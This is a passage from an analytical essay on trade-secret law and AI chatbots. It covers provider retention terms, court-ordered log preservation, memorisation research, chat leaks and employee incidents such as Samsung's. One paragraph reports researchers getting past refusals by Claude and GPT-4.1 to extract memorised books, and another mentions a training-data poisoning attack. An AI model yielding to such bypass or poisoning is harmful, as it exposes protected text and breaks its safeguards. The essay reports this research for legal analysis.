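By contrast, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, announced that zero retention would remain available on the company's most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system automatically looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of activity. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system. The customer can keep the monitored data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and the system sends warnings to the customer's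 staff without requiring review by Anthropic employees.

As of November, the 30-day rule still applied by default to Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can get zero retention for their own internal applications while they wait for the new system, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement. On Amazon's cloud, the arrangement lasts until December 31, 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1, according to the copy of Amazon's announcement in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. For customers without the arrangement, the announcement says that Amazon itself keeps the prompts for human safety review and does not have to share them with Anthropic. A company that uses Claude through Amazon without the arrangement therefore needs to check what Amazon has promised.

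None of this removes the duty of confidentiality. The Anthropic clause on these models overrides earlier promises about retention and allows safety reviews, but the rest of the business contract still applies. A provider that keeps prompts under a duty of confidentiality has not made them public, just as a supplier under a similar duty has not made a customer's drawings public by keeping them in a locked cabinet for 30 days. A customer with zero retention still needs that duty, because the provider's computers must handle the text to answer it.

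IPWatchdog points out that an opponent at trial could still use the provider's retention of data for abuse monitoring to challenge the owner's precautions. This objection seems weak if the owner never needed zero retention. It would be more persuasive if the coating company had told its staff to put furnace settings only into services with zero retention, then let them switch to a newer model without noticing that zero retention no longer applied.

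### When a court wants the chats

The business contracts let providers disclose customer data when the law requires it. Anthropic promises to notify the customer promptly, unless expressly prohibited, and to cooperate in efforts to narrow the demand. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer. Ordinary NDAs have similar clauses, because nobody can contract out of a court order. But a provider holds text from many millions of people, so a single lawsuit can reach the data of users who aren't involved in it.

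The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in the Southern District of New York. They wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they feared that OpenAI was deleting it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked it to delete them.

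OpenAI told users that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. Team was a plan for small businesses, so having a business account did not always keep a customer's logs outside the order. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

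The parties then fought over who could see a sample of 20 million consumer conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. He thought removing identifying details and the protective order in the case gave users enough privacy. He also distinguished the users from people the government had secretly wiretapped, because ChatGPT users had submitted their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

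Judge Stein was weighing privacy interests and did not discuss trade secrets. Removing names would do little for a coating company whose settings were in the sample. The protective order would help more, since it limits what the publishers' lawyers and experts may do with what they read. A secret that was still protected beforehand should not be forfeited, because a court compelled the disclosure and the recipients had to keep the material confidential. An owner that had relied on deleting its chats would have been worse off, though, because during those months deleting a conversation on a covered account removed it from the user's view but left a copy in OpenAI's storage.

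### The lawsuit over human reviewers

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about the privacy of their conversations. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has found these allegations to be true.

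The suit could hurt or help a trade secret owner. If outside reviewers read the coating settings, more people know them, and a rival's lawyer would ask whether each reviewer had agreed to keep them confidential. But if OpenAI misled users about who would read their chats, the owner could argue that it had consented to less disclosure than occurred, and that OpenAI had obtained the secret by misrepresentation. The owner would still need to identify a misleading statement, probably outside the consumer terms, which don't promise that no human will read a chat.

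### Is a business contract as good as a non-disclosure agreement?

If the coating company can give its settings to a furnace manufacturer under an NDA, it seems arbitrary to say it can't give them to Anthropic under a contract with the same obligations. IPWatchdog makes this comparison, describing Anthropic's business contract as functionally equivalent to an NDA with a consultant. It adds that independent audits of the provider's security help show that the owner's choice was reasonable.

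Anthropic's contract has the usual parts of an NDA, including a limited purpose, a need-to-know rule, a standard of care and a duty to destroy the information on request. It is better than many NDAs in one respect, because it covers every prompt automatically. A business customer can also produce the clause as evidence, whereas Metallurgical had to rely on its president's memory of having mentioned confidentiality to Bielefeldt.

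However, a furnace manufacturer knows which drawings are secret and which customer they came from, while an AI provider receives enormous amounts of text, most of which no one there reads. The provider may also serve the customer's competitors. It writes the contract and can change it. Anthropic, for example, may change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. In June, a new model quickly changed the position of businesses that had negotiated zero retention.

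The remedies are also more limited. Anthropic's liability for breaking its confidentiality promise is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and the customer cannot recover lost profits. Suppose the coating company's settings are worth $10 million and it pays $40,000 a year for Claude. If Anthropic carelessly leaked the settings, the company could recover at most $40,000 under the contract. OpenAI allows claims for lost profits when it breaches confidentiality, but caps the total at a year's fees unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Both contracts send most disputes to private arbitration but allow the customer to seek an injunction. OpenAI acknowledges in its agreement that money alone would not be a sufficient remedy for a wrongful disclosure.

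These differences affect how much protection the owner gets in practice, but a provider that has signed a confidentiality clause is still bound by it, even if breaking it would cost little. NDAs between companies also sometimes cap damages, and a customer can rarely check at a supplier's office who has opened its files. A business contract of this kind should therefore count as an NDA under the third premise.

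It is harder to say whether such a contract also amounts to reasonable measures. According to IPWatchdog, an enterprise licence alone is unlikely to be enough, because courts will also look at who could use the system and what the company told its staff. Vinti and Choy warn that enterprise licences and promises not to train on customer data can create a "false sense of security". They would treat confidentiality, a ban on training and a right to deletion as the minimum, and suggest that some customers could also negotiate a ban on human review or a right to audit the provider. OpenAI's standard agreement offers customers a copy of its auditors' reports once a year, which is useful but doesn't let them inspect anything themselves.

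The company's enterprise agreement also applies only to the accounts it covers, so it does not protect a prompt that an engineer sends from a personal account.

### If the provider breaks its promise

A provider that breaks a duty of confidentiality may itself commit misappropriation, a consequence that people who argue for forfeiture tend to overlook. If Anthropic sold a business customer's furnace settings to a competitor, it would breach its contract and probably violate the DTSA.

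The coating company would not forfeit its trade secret protection if Anthropic sold the settings. The company had disclosed them only to a recipient that promised to protect them, as the law allows, and the later breach would be Anthropic's wrong. The Supreme Court likewise accepted that Monsanto might have a claim over data it had submitted under the government's guarantee. Monsanto could have had no such claim if submitting the data had already ended its rights. A competitor that bought the settings knowing where they came from would also be liable.

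Training in breach of the contract is a less certain case. The owner would argue that the provider used the settings to improve a product, which the contract forbade. The provider might reply that adjusting a model's weights with a page of text is not using the secret, because the provider never coated a turbine blade with those settings. The owner seems to have the better argument, since the provider would have taken commercial advantage of text that it had agreed to use only for the customer. But a court might want evidence that the model had retained something of the settings, and the owner would struggle to get that evidence without access to the provider's records.

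In every version of this dispute, the user would have to discover that OpenAI had taken the secret, which Written Description says would be very hard. The post also argues that OpenAI could not become the rightful owner of a secret it took without permission, because the DTSA defines an owner as someone with rightful title or a licence. That argument would also apply to consumer accounts, but those users would first have to explain what duty OpenAI had broken.

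While most of the industry doesn't know the settings, the owner's best remedy would be an injunction against further use. If competitors learned them, the owner would be left with a claim for damages, and the provider would invoke its liability cap. Anthropic's cap is written to cover non-contract claims too, as far as the law permits, so the parties would have to argue about whether it limits damages for deliberate theft.

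## Whether outsiders can get back what users typed

Much of the worry about chatbots and trade secrets is that a competitor could ask one about coating cycles and get back the settings that the turbine-coating company's engineer typed. For this to happen through training, the provider has to train a model on the engineer's page, the model has to memorise the settings, and the competitor has to find a way to extract them. Researchers have shown that models can memorise and output training text, but public sources up to December 2026 record no case in which an outsider recovered a company's secret from a model trained on its chats. Outsiders have obtained users' text in simpler ways, such as through shared links and break-ins at providers.

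### How researchers measure memorisation

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could complete passages of its training data word for word when given a short opening. According to *CTIGuardian* (2025), a paper on leaks from specially trained models, Nasr and colleagues extended the idea to ChatGPT in 2023. They showed that a commercial chatbot could also reveal training text.

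The standard test uses 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a text that researchers know was in the training data. They give the model the first 50, have it always choose the most likely next token, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. But chatbots usually pick at random among several likely tokens, so a passage that doesn't appear on one attempt may appear on a later one. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed measuring the chance that a user who asks many times gets the passage at least once.

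The chance that a single attempt reproduces a passage is the product of the chances of its individual tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, the whole passage comes out only about 0.5% of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

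Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a competitor's query with the real coating settings. After 100 queries, the competitor has about a 1% chance of having seen them. After 10,000 queries the chance is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and after 30,000 it is about 95%.

A competitor could automate that many queries. But on average only one answer in 10,000 would contain the real settings, and the competitor would have no obvious way to tell which one. Researchers can check each answer against the original text, while the competitor would have to test the candidates in a furnace, which costs money and comes close to developing the process independently.

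Even a correct answer does not prove that the model memorised anything, because it may have been a good guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens by running the same test on similar text that cannot have been in the model's training data. The test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but guessing alone could explain a rate of 1.84%. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation may have been guessing. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

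This problem affects furnace settings more than novels because the settings are short. A model might give the right hold time because most of the industry uses something similar. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a model could still complete a significant number of 1,000 sequences removed from its training data, though near-copies left in the data may explain some of these. If a model can produce the company's hold time without training on the engineer's page, the prompt has done no harm, but a rival could argue that the hold time was readily ascertainable all along.

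A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 queries per passage. The least likely passages that still count as evidence of memorisation are practically impossible to extract. For a passage with a probability of 10^−21, a user sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

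### Books that models have memorised

Models memorise more when they are larger and when a text appears more often in the training data, and they reproduce more when the prompt includes a longer stretch of the original. *Memorization* (2025), a study of books, takes these three findings from earlier research. All three make it easier to extract a famous novel, which has many copies and quotations online and an opening that anyone can look up.

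*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose developers had published the weights. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and the researchers got a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by giving the model its first few words.

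Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to prevent this. Between August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four of them (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In their best runs with a Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers needed 258 attempts to get around the refusals with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

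These are the most striking results. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked again in December 2025. Teaching a model to refuse may also leave the memorised text in place. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training can bring back word-for-word recall of copyrighted books in GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models.

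The coating company's page of settings is probably at less risk than these books. The engineer typed it once, and nobody has quoted it online. A competitor doesn't know how it begins and has no copy to check the answers against. Models also don't memorise everything in their training data. The Llama model that had memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code* showed almost no sign of having memorised *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data.

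Models can also memorise only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on datasets of different sizes and estimated that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights). Once a model reached this limit, it memorised less of any particular text and relied more on general patterns. If the figure holds for OpenLLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, that model can memorise less than a twentieth of a bit per token. This is only an average, though. The Harry Potter results show that a model can memorise much more of some texts than others, and a page of furnace settings would take up very little of its capacity.

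### A secret that appears only a few times

Experiments with planted secrets are closer to the engineer's situation than experiments with books. Researchers put invented or selected details into the training data, vary how often they appear, and then try to get them back from the model. Most of this work uses fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used email addresses and phone numbers. After training, they gave the model the words that had come just before each one and checked whether it supplied the rest. In one experiment they took the same 50 details and trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with each detail appearing a different number of times:

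| Appearances in the training data | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The zero recovery rate for text that appeared once is encouraging, particularly because the model went through the data three times. But the rate rises steeply between one and ten appearances. An engineer who pastes the same page into a new chat every morning while troubleshooting a furnace could reach ten appearances in two weeks, unless the provider removes duplicates before training. The rise came at different points in different models. For Gemma-3-1B, the rate was almost zero at ten appearances but 61.7% at fifty. All the models were small, with one or two billion parameters, and larger ones may memorise text after fewer appearances.

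Noor and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise. They recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. But the method made the models perform worse. One model's accuracy on a language reasoning task fell from about 79% to 47%, a loss that a provider selling a general assistant would be reluctant to accept.

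An experiment by OpenAI researchers is probably the closest match to a user typing a secret into a prompt. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' questions and added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code. In one version, the code appeared in both the customer's message and the reply the model was trained to give. In the other, they blanked the code out of the message but left it in the reply. They then hid the code and measured how highly the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities.

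The model learned almost nothing about the code when it had been visible in the message. Even after 64 appearances, the correct code typically ranked lower than 4,300th, little better than chance. When the code had been missing from the message, it typically ranked first after only 16 appearances. In this kind of training, the developer corrects the model only on its reply, so the model can do well by copying a code that is in the message instead of remembering it. It has to associate the code with the customer only when the message leaves the code out.

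The engineer's prompt resembles the safer version, because the page contains the settings and the reply would probably repeat some of them. This is good news for the company, but the finding does not cover a provider that trains on users' messages as well as the replies. And a provider that removed numbers from users' messages to protect their privacy, but left them in the replies, would recreate the riskier version.

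How easily a secret leaked also depended on the surrounding data. In a related test, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model that reads screenshots, with the codes blanked out of the images. Codes that appeared only twice typically ranked first among 20,000 candidates if the data also contained other codes that appeared more often, but ranked lower if it didn't. So there is no known number of appearances below which a secret is always safe. *Train Once, Answer All*, which planted conversations in a model's original training data 1, 4 or 16 times, also found that leakage depended on the kind of secret.

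A determined attacker might recover more than these tests suggest. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that standard measurements can underestimate the risk because they try only a limited range of ways to generate answers. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who can add text to the training data can make a model reveal a separate record that the attacker has never seen, with up to 100% success in some tests. A provider that trains on consumer chats accepts text from anyone with an account, so a competitor might not have to break in to try this, but would still have to get enough text past the provider's filters and into a very large body of training data.

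Researchers have also attacked models trained on conversations. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) tries to recover details such as a customer's preferred food and booking time from bots that handle reservations, and describes this as inherently difficult. The bots were research systems, not a commercial chatbot trained on its users' chats.

The lack of a documented case is limited evidence that outsiders can't extract secrets, because a competitor who extracted the coating settings would have every reason to keep quiet, and the company might assume that a former employee had leaked them. Secrets do end up in training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in datasets on a public site used by AI developers. But anyone could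 download those datasets and read the credentials directly, so the finding doesn't show that a model trained on private chats would reveal secrets from them.

### Testing whether a provider trains on chats

Customers normally have to trust a provider's promise not to train on their text. *Dye4AI* (Wang, Sun and Zhai, 2024) proposes a way to check. It is named after dye testing, in which engineers put something traceable into a system and watch where it comes out.

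A customer can test whether a provider trains on its chats by planting numbers in them. The customer uses a standard scrambling function to turn its digital signature into eight numbers between 0 and 65,535. In a chat, it gives the model three random numbers as the start of a series and asks for the next one. Whatever the model answers, the customer says the correct answer is the first of the eight numbers, invents a reason, and checks that the model now repeats it. It does the same for the other seven numbers in separate chats. Later, it opens new chats and asks the model to continue the series. A model that has not trained on the earlier chats has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing a given number, so even one match is strong evidence that the provider used them. Because the numbers come from the customer's signature, the customer can also show that it created them.

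Wang and colleagues tested the method on six open models, which they fine-tuned themselves on the planted chats mixed with about 52,000 ordinary examples. With ten planted chats for each number, OpenLLaMA-13B produced five of the eight numbers at the first attempt, while two smaller and weaker models produced none. As few as two chats per number were enough to get a match from OpenLLaMA-13B.

The models in these tests learned the correct number even though it was visible earlier in the conversation. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI researchers' finding that models hardly memorise a code they can copy. Wang and colleagues repeated the training up to ten times, which may explain some of the difference. They may also have trained the models on the customer's side of the conversation. Either way, the coating company shouldn't assume that a model won't memorise its settings just because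 it can copy them from the conversation.

Nobody has yet shown that Dye4AI works on a commercial service. Ten planted chats per number made up 0.15% of the training examples, and even two per number would make up about 0.03%. One customer's chats would be a far smaller share at a provider with many millions of users. Further training also made the numbers harder to recover. OpenLLaMA-7B got 46 out of 56 attempts right just after training on the planted chats, 19 after five more rounds on ordinary data, and 3 after fifteen. A provider might also filter out the planted chats because they look unusual. If the company ran the test, a match would be good evidence that the provider had broken a promise not to train, but the company would learn very little without one.

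### Leaks that need no training

A failure in the provider's ordinary software can show a user's chats to strangers, without anyone extracting data from the model. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source program let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The first message of a new chat may also have been visible to another user who was active at about the same time. A title such as "Shorter coating cycle for turbine blades" would reveal what the company was working on but not its method, while a first message could contain the whole page of settings.

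Shared links have exposed far more text. ChatGPT and similar services let users create a web address where other people can read a conversation. In 2025, search engines began listing some of these pages, so strangers could find them by searching for words they contained. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites reports that Google had indexed ChatGPT conversations and about 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2026, people found thousands of Claude conversations through Google, including some that contained cryptocurrency keys or medical records. *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026), a Swedish news article, reports that Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

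These leaks affected conversations that users had chosen to share, although many users probably expected only a colleague to read the page. An attacker could also have used a shared link to reach conversations that nobody had shared. In October 2026, security researchers told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT's website that let them hide malicious code in a shared chat. If a logged-in user opened the link, the code could copy all of that user's private messages to another server. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days later and that the researchers had tested it only on their own accounts.

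Smaller companies that stand between the user and the model can be a weaker point. One such company, 302.ai, sells access to many models through one service. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that one of 302.ai's online storage areas had exposed 17.6 million files. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, but that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the files also included business documents.

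The best evidence on a secret typed only once comes from a test that security researcher HD Moore ran for Dragos, a security company. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt went to one provider and contained a fake secret used nowhere else, such as a password, a web address or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Moore controlled the systems the secrets led to, so he could see when someone tried to use one and work out which provider had received it.

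Researchers put two million fake secrets into AI prompts, and third parties opened the planted web addresses and used the planted Amazon keys, according to BagheeraAltered's newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026). Some of the unauthorised access came from companies that supply computing power through marketplaces, where a customer may not know whose machine is running the model. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that attackers had breached three providers without the providers knowing, that resellers had logged customers' prompts, and that some services had ignored privacy settings.

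This test is more relevant to the coating company than the memorisation studies, because it followed prompts through real services and needed each secret to appear only once. It does not show that every provider leaks, and a company that deals directly with a large provider avoids the resellers and marketplaces. Moore's secrets were also unusually attractive to thieves. A thief can automatically find an Amazon key in stolen text and use it within seconds, whereas a page of furnace settings is valuable only to someone who recognises it and knows a buyer. However, Moore could detect a theft only if the thief tried to use the secret, so a rival who only read the coating settings would go undetected.

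### When a leak makes a secret generally known

A leak to one stranger doesn't usually make a secret generally known in the industry, and text that a model has memorised but nobody has extracted is even further from being generally known.

If a model gave the coating settings to anyone who asked an ordinary question about coating cycles, however, a rival could argue that they were readily ascertainable, even if few people had asked so far. This argument weakens as extraction gets harder. If the rival needed the opening lines of the engineer's page, tens of thousands of queries and a way around the provider's safeguards, it would be odd to call the settings readily ascertainable. Cooper and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that the practical copyright risk may be fairly limited if it takes thousands of prompts to reproduce a work once. Getting around safeguards might also count as improper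 means.

No trade secret ruling in public sources seems to decide how much effort is too much. A court would at least need sound evidence about what the model can do. Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that people now often cite extraction research in lawsuits without always checking whether the method was valid or the conclusion went too far. If a rival's expert showed that a model could state the company's hold time, the company should ask whether the model did equally well on settings it could not have seen in training. The company would have to answer the same question if it accused a competitor of extracting the settings from a chatbot.

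A shared chat that appears in search results is much closer to the church documents in *Netcom*, which lost protection because potential competitors could read them online. Someone who searched for the name of an alloy and the word "coating" might find the engineer's page without doing anything improper. The company's best reply would be the argument from *Bunner* that the page was so obscure, or online so briefly, that nobody in the industry saw it. One conversation among 370,000 may well be obscure, but a search engine makes it much easier to find for anyone who knows which words to look for. The company would therefore need to get the page taken down quickly and look for records of who had visited it.

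If a thief breaks into a provider and steals the settings, they remain secret as long as only the thief and a few buyers have them. The company could sue the thief and any buyers who knew where the settings came from. If the thief posts the settings online and the industry reads them, the company probably loses the secret.

An unlocked storage area such as 302.ai's falls somewhere in between, because the files were open to outsiders but may have had no outside readers. The court file in the church's litigation was similar, and the two courts that considered it disagreed about how much availability alone should count. The Northern District of California refused to assume that the material had become generally known. That approach seems better suited to an exposed storage area, because competitors would have had to discover the storage area, whereas they already know that court files exist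 and how to ask for them.

### Why a low risk does not prove reasonable care

The coating company might want to show a judge the experiment in which nobody recovered a detail that appeared once. This would help it answer a claim that the settings had become generally known through training. It would do much less to prove that the company had taken reasonable measures, because those depend on what the company did to protect the settings. If the engineer pasted them into a consumer account without checking its terms, and nobody at the company had considered the matter, the company was lucky that the model didn't memorise them, and finding a helpful study three years later wouldn't count as a precaution.

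The rule from *Monsanto* does not depend on how likely a leak is. A provider that is free to disclose the settings remains free to do so even if its models never memorise them. The training studies also measure only leaks through memorisation, not the risk that a reviewer reads the page or a reseller keeps a copy.

Still, a court should consider how likely outsiders are to recover the data, since it has little reason to demand expensive protection against a remote danger. If the company had studied the risk, chosen an account that excluded its prompts from training, and told its engineers to leave out the most valuable numbers, it could use the research to explain why it hadn't banned hosted models altogether.

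A leak doesn't prove that the company was careless. If it picked a provider that had promised confidentiality and had a good security record, and attackers broke in, it is in much the same position as a company whose supplier is burgled. The defence is harder for a company that sends its settings through a cheap reseller it knows nothing about. Since Dragos published its results in November 2026, such a company would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the danger.

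## When employees or partners paste secrets without permission

The argument for forfeiture finally assumes that the owner disclosed the secret. Trinidad couldn't dispute this, because she had typed her frameworks into ChatGPT herself. A company's secrets usually reach a chatbot through an employee or contractor, whom the company may have told not to share them. The sentence in *Monsanto* is about an owner who tells others a secret, so a company whose employee disobeyed instructions can argue that the rule does not apply. The strength of that argument depends on what the company allowed before the prompt and what it did afterwards.

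### The Samsung engineers

The best-known incidents happened at Samsung Electronics in March 2023. Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at work because it feared leaks. On March 11 its semiconductor division lifted the block, while the division that makes phones and appliances kept it. Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reports that the semiconductor division wanted its staff to keep up with the technology, and that it sent them a notice to be careful about security and not to enter private information. Less than 20 days later, Samsung had identified three incidents:

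- An employee got an error from a program that downloads data from the equipment measurement database, pasted in all of the faulty source code and asked for a fix.
- Another employee pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it.
- A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text with an app from the Korean company Naver, and gave the text to ChatGPT to write the minutes.

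All three were trying to do their jobs. The meeting had also passed through two outside services by the time ChatGPT summarised it.

Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, about a thousand characters of code. That would stop someone from pasting a whole program, but the turbine-coating company's temperatures, hold times and gas flows would fit easily. Samsung also began investigating the employees and told staff that it could not retrieve text sent to ChatGPT.

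At the start of May, Samsung went further and banned generative AI on company computers, tablets, phones and internal networks, according to a memo described in a Bloomberg story republished by Carrier Management (2023). The memo asked employees who used such tools on their own devices not to submit company information, and warned that they could be fired for breaking the rules. Samsung called the restriction temporary. The semiconductor division limited its use of the tools but did not ban them entirely, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*.

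The memo dated the source code leak to April, but Jeong's article appeared on March 30. There may have been another incident, or the memo's date may be wrong. Fortune (2023) notes that the memo gave no specifics.

There is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI saw the code or the minutes, although news reports called these incidents leaks. Samsung's staff had given them to a company that could train on them, and Samsung was worried about what might happen next. OpenAI did have a confirmed exposure that same month. CIO Dive reports that the bug that showed some users the titles of other people's chats also exposed payment information, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, for 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. If the coating company's engineer pasted a page of settings into ChatGPT, the company would be in Samsung's position unless it had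 evidence that someone outside OpenAI had seen the page.

Samsung has since changed its approach. In June 2026 its phone and appliance division announced that employees could use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). The division chose them after a pilot with 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Later that month OpenAI agreed to supply Samsung with ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding agent, Codex (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*). An engineer who pastes code into an approved account now has permission, so any argument about forfeiture would depend on Samsung's contract with the provider.

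### The acting head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the US government's networks. In January 2026, Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) cites officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, who said that Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most employees, and that the uploads set off several automated alerts in the first week of August 2025.

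CISA disputes part of this. Its spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short-term and limited. She also said he last used it in mid-July, which doesn't fit with alerts in August. DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but it is unclear what they concluded. In February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala asking for a list of everything he had uploaded. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents and, if not, why not. New India Abroad reports that DHS later reassigned Gottumukkala from CISA, while Congress was also looking into other matters at the agency.

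As with Samsung, nobody has shown that the documents reached anyone outside OpenAI. Nobody has claimed that they were trade secrets either, but the case shows two ways a ban can fail to help an owner. First, an exception can undo it. The department could say that it had allowed Gottumukkala to use the tool but not to upload these documents, but it would then need a record of what it had told him, which Grassley asked for. Second, the person who breaks the ban may be senior enough to authorise the disclosure. If the chief executive of the coating company pasted in the furnace settings, the company could hardly say that it had not authorised this, because the chief executive normally decides what the company authorises.

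### How often staff paste confidential text

Nobody has a good measure of how often employees give trade secrets to chatbots. The most widely quoted early figures come from Cyberhaven, which sells software that detects employees moving company data. According to Rappler, a Philippine news site, Cyberhaven found that by March 21, 2023, 8.2% of employees had used ChatGPT at work and 6.5% had pasted company data into it. These figures suggest that about four in five of those who used ChatGPT at work had given it company data.

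Cyberhaven has an interest in making the problem look serious. "Company data" is also a much broader category than trade secrets and could include a press release that an employee wanted to shorten. The figures date from the first months of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about the present, when many employers supply the tools.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) covers real conversations, but it counts personal information rather than trade secrets. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per internet address, from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access. They used a commercial Microsoft tool to search for personal details and GPT-4 to label each conversation by task and sensitive topic. They checked 20 of GPT-4's positive labels in each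 category by hand and dropped the categories where it did badly. GPT-4's accuracy averaged 87% on the remaining topics.

More than 70% of the WildChat conversations contained some personal detail, and almost 15% touched on another sensitive subject, such as drug use. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because most of the details were names of people and organisations, some of the people were characters in stories users had requested, and the detection tool mistook some code for web addresses. WildChat's users were not a sample of employees, and the researchers warn that the free service may have attracted people with more sensitive or forbidden requests.

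In one of their examples, a user asked for help with a business message saying that someone had agreed to a price of 1.75 instead of 2.00. The detection tool flagged the first names but missed the price, which is what a competitor would want to know. A page of furnace settings might contain no names, so a company that checks prompts only for personal data could miss it.

A judge can't tell from this evidence how likely the coating company's own engineers were to paste in its settings, but the company would struggle to claim that the possibility never occurred to it. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup had banned or restricted ChatGPT by February 2023, weeks before Samsung's semiconductor division allowed it. In Samsung's survey that April, 65% of respondents said such tools were a security risk.

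### Whose act is it?

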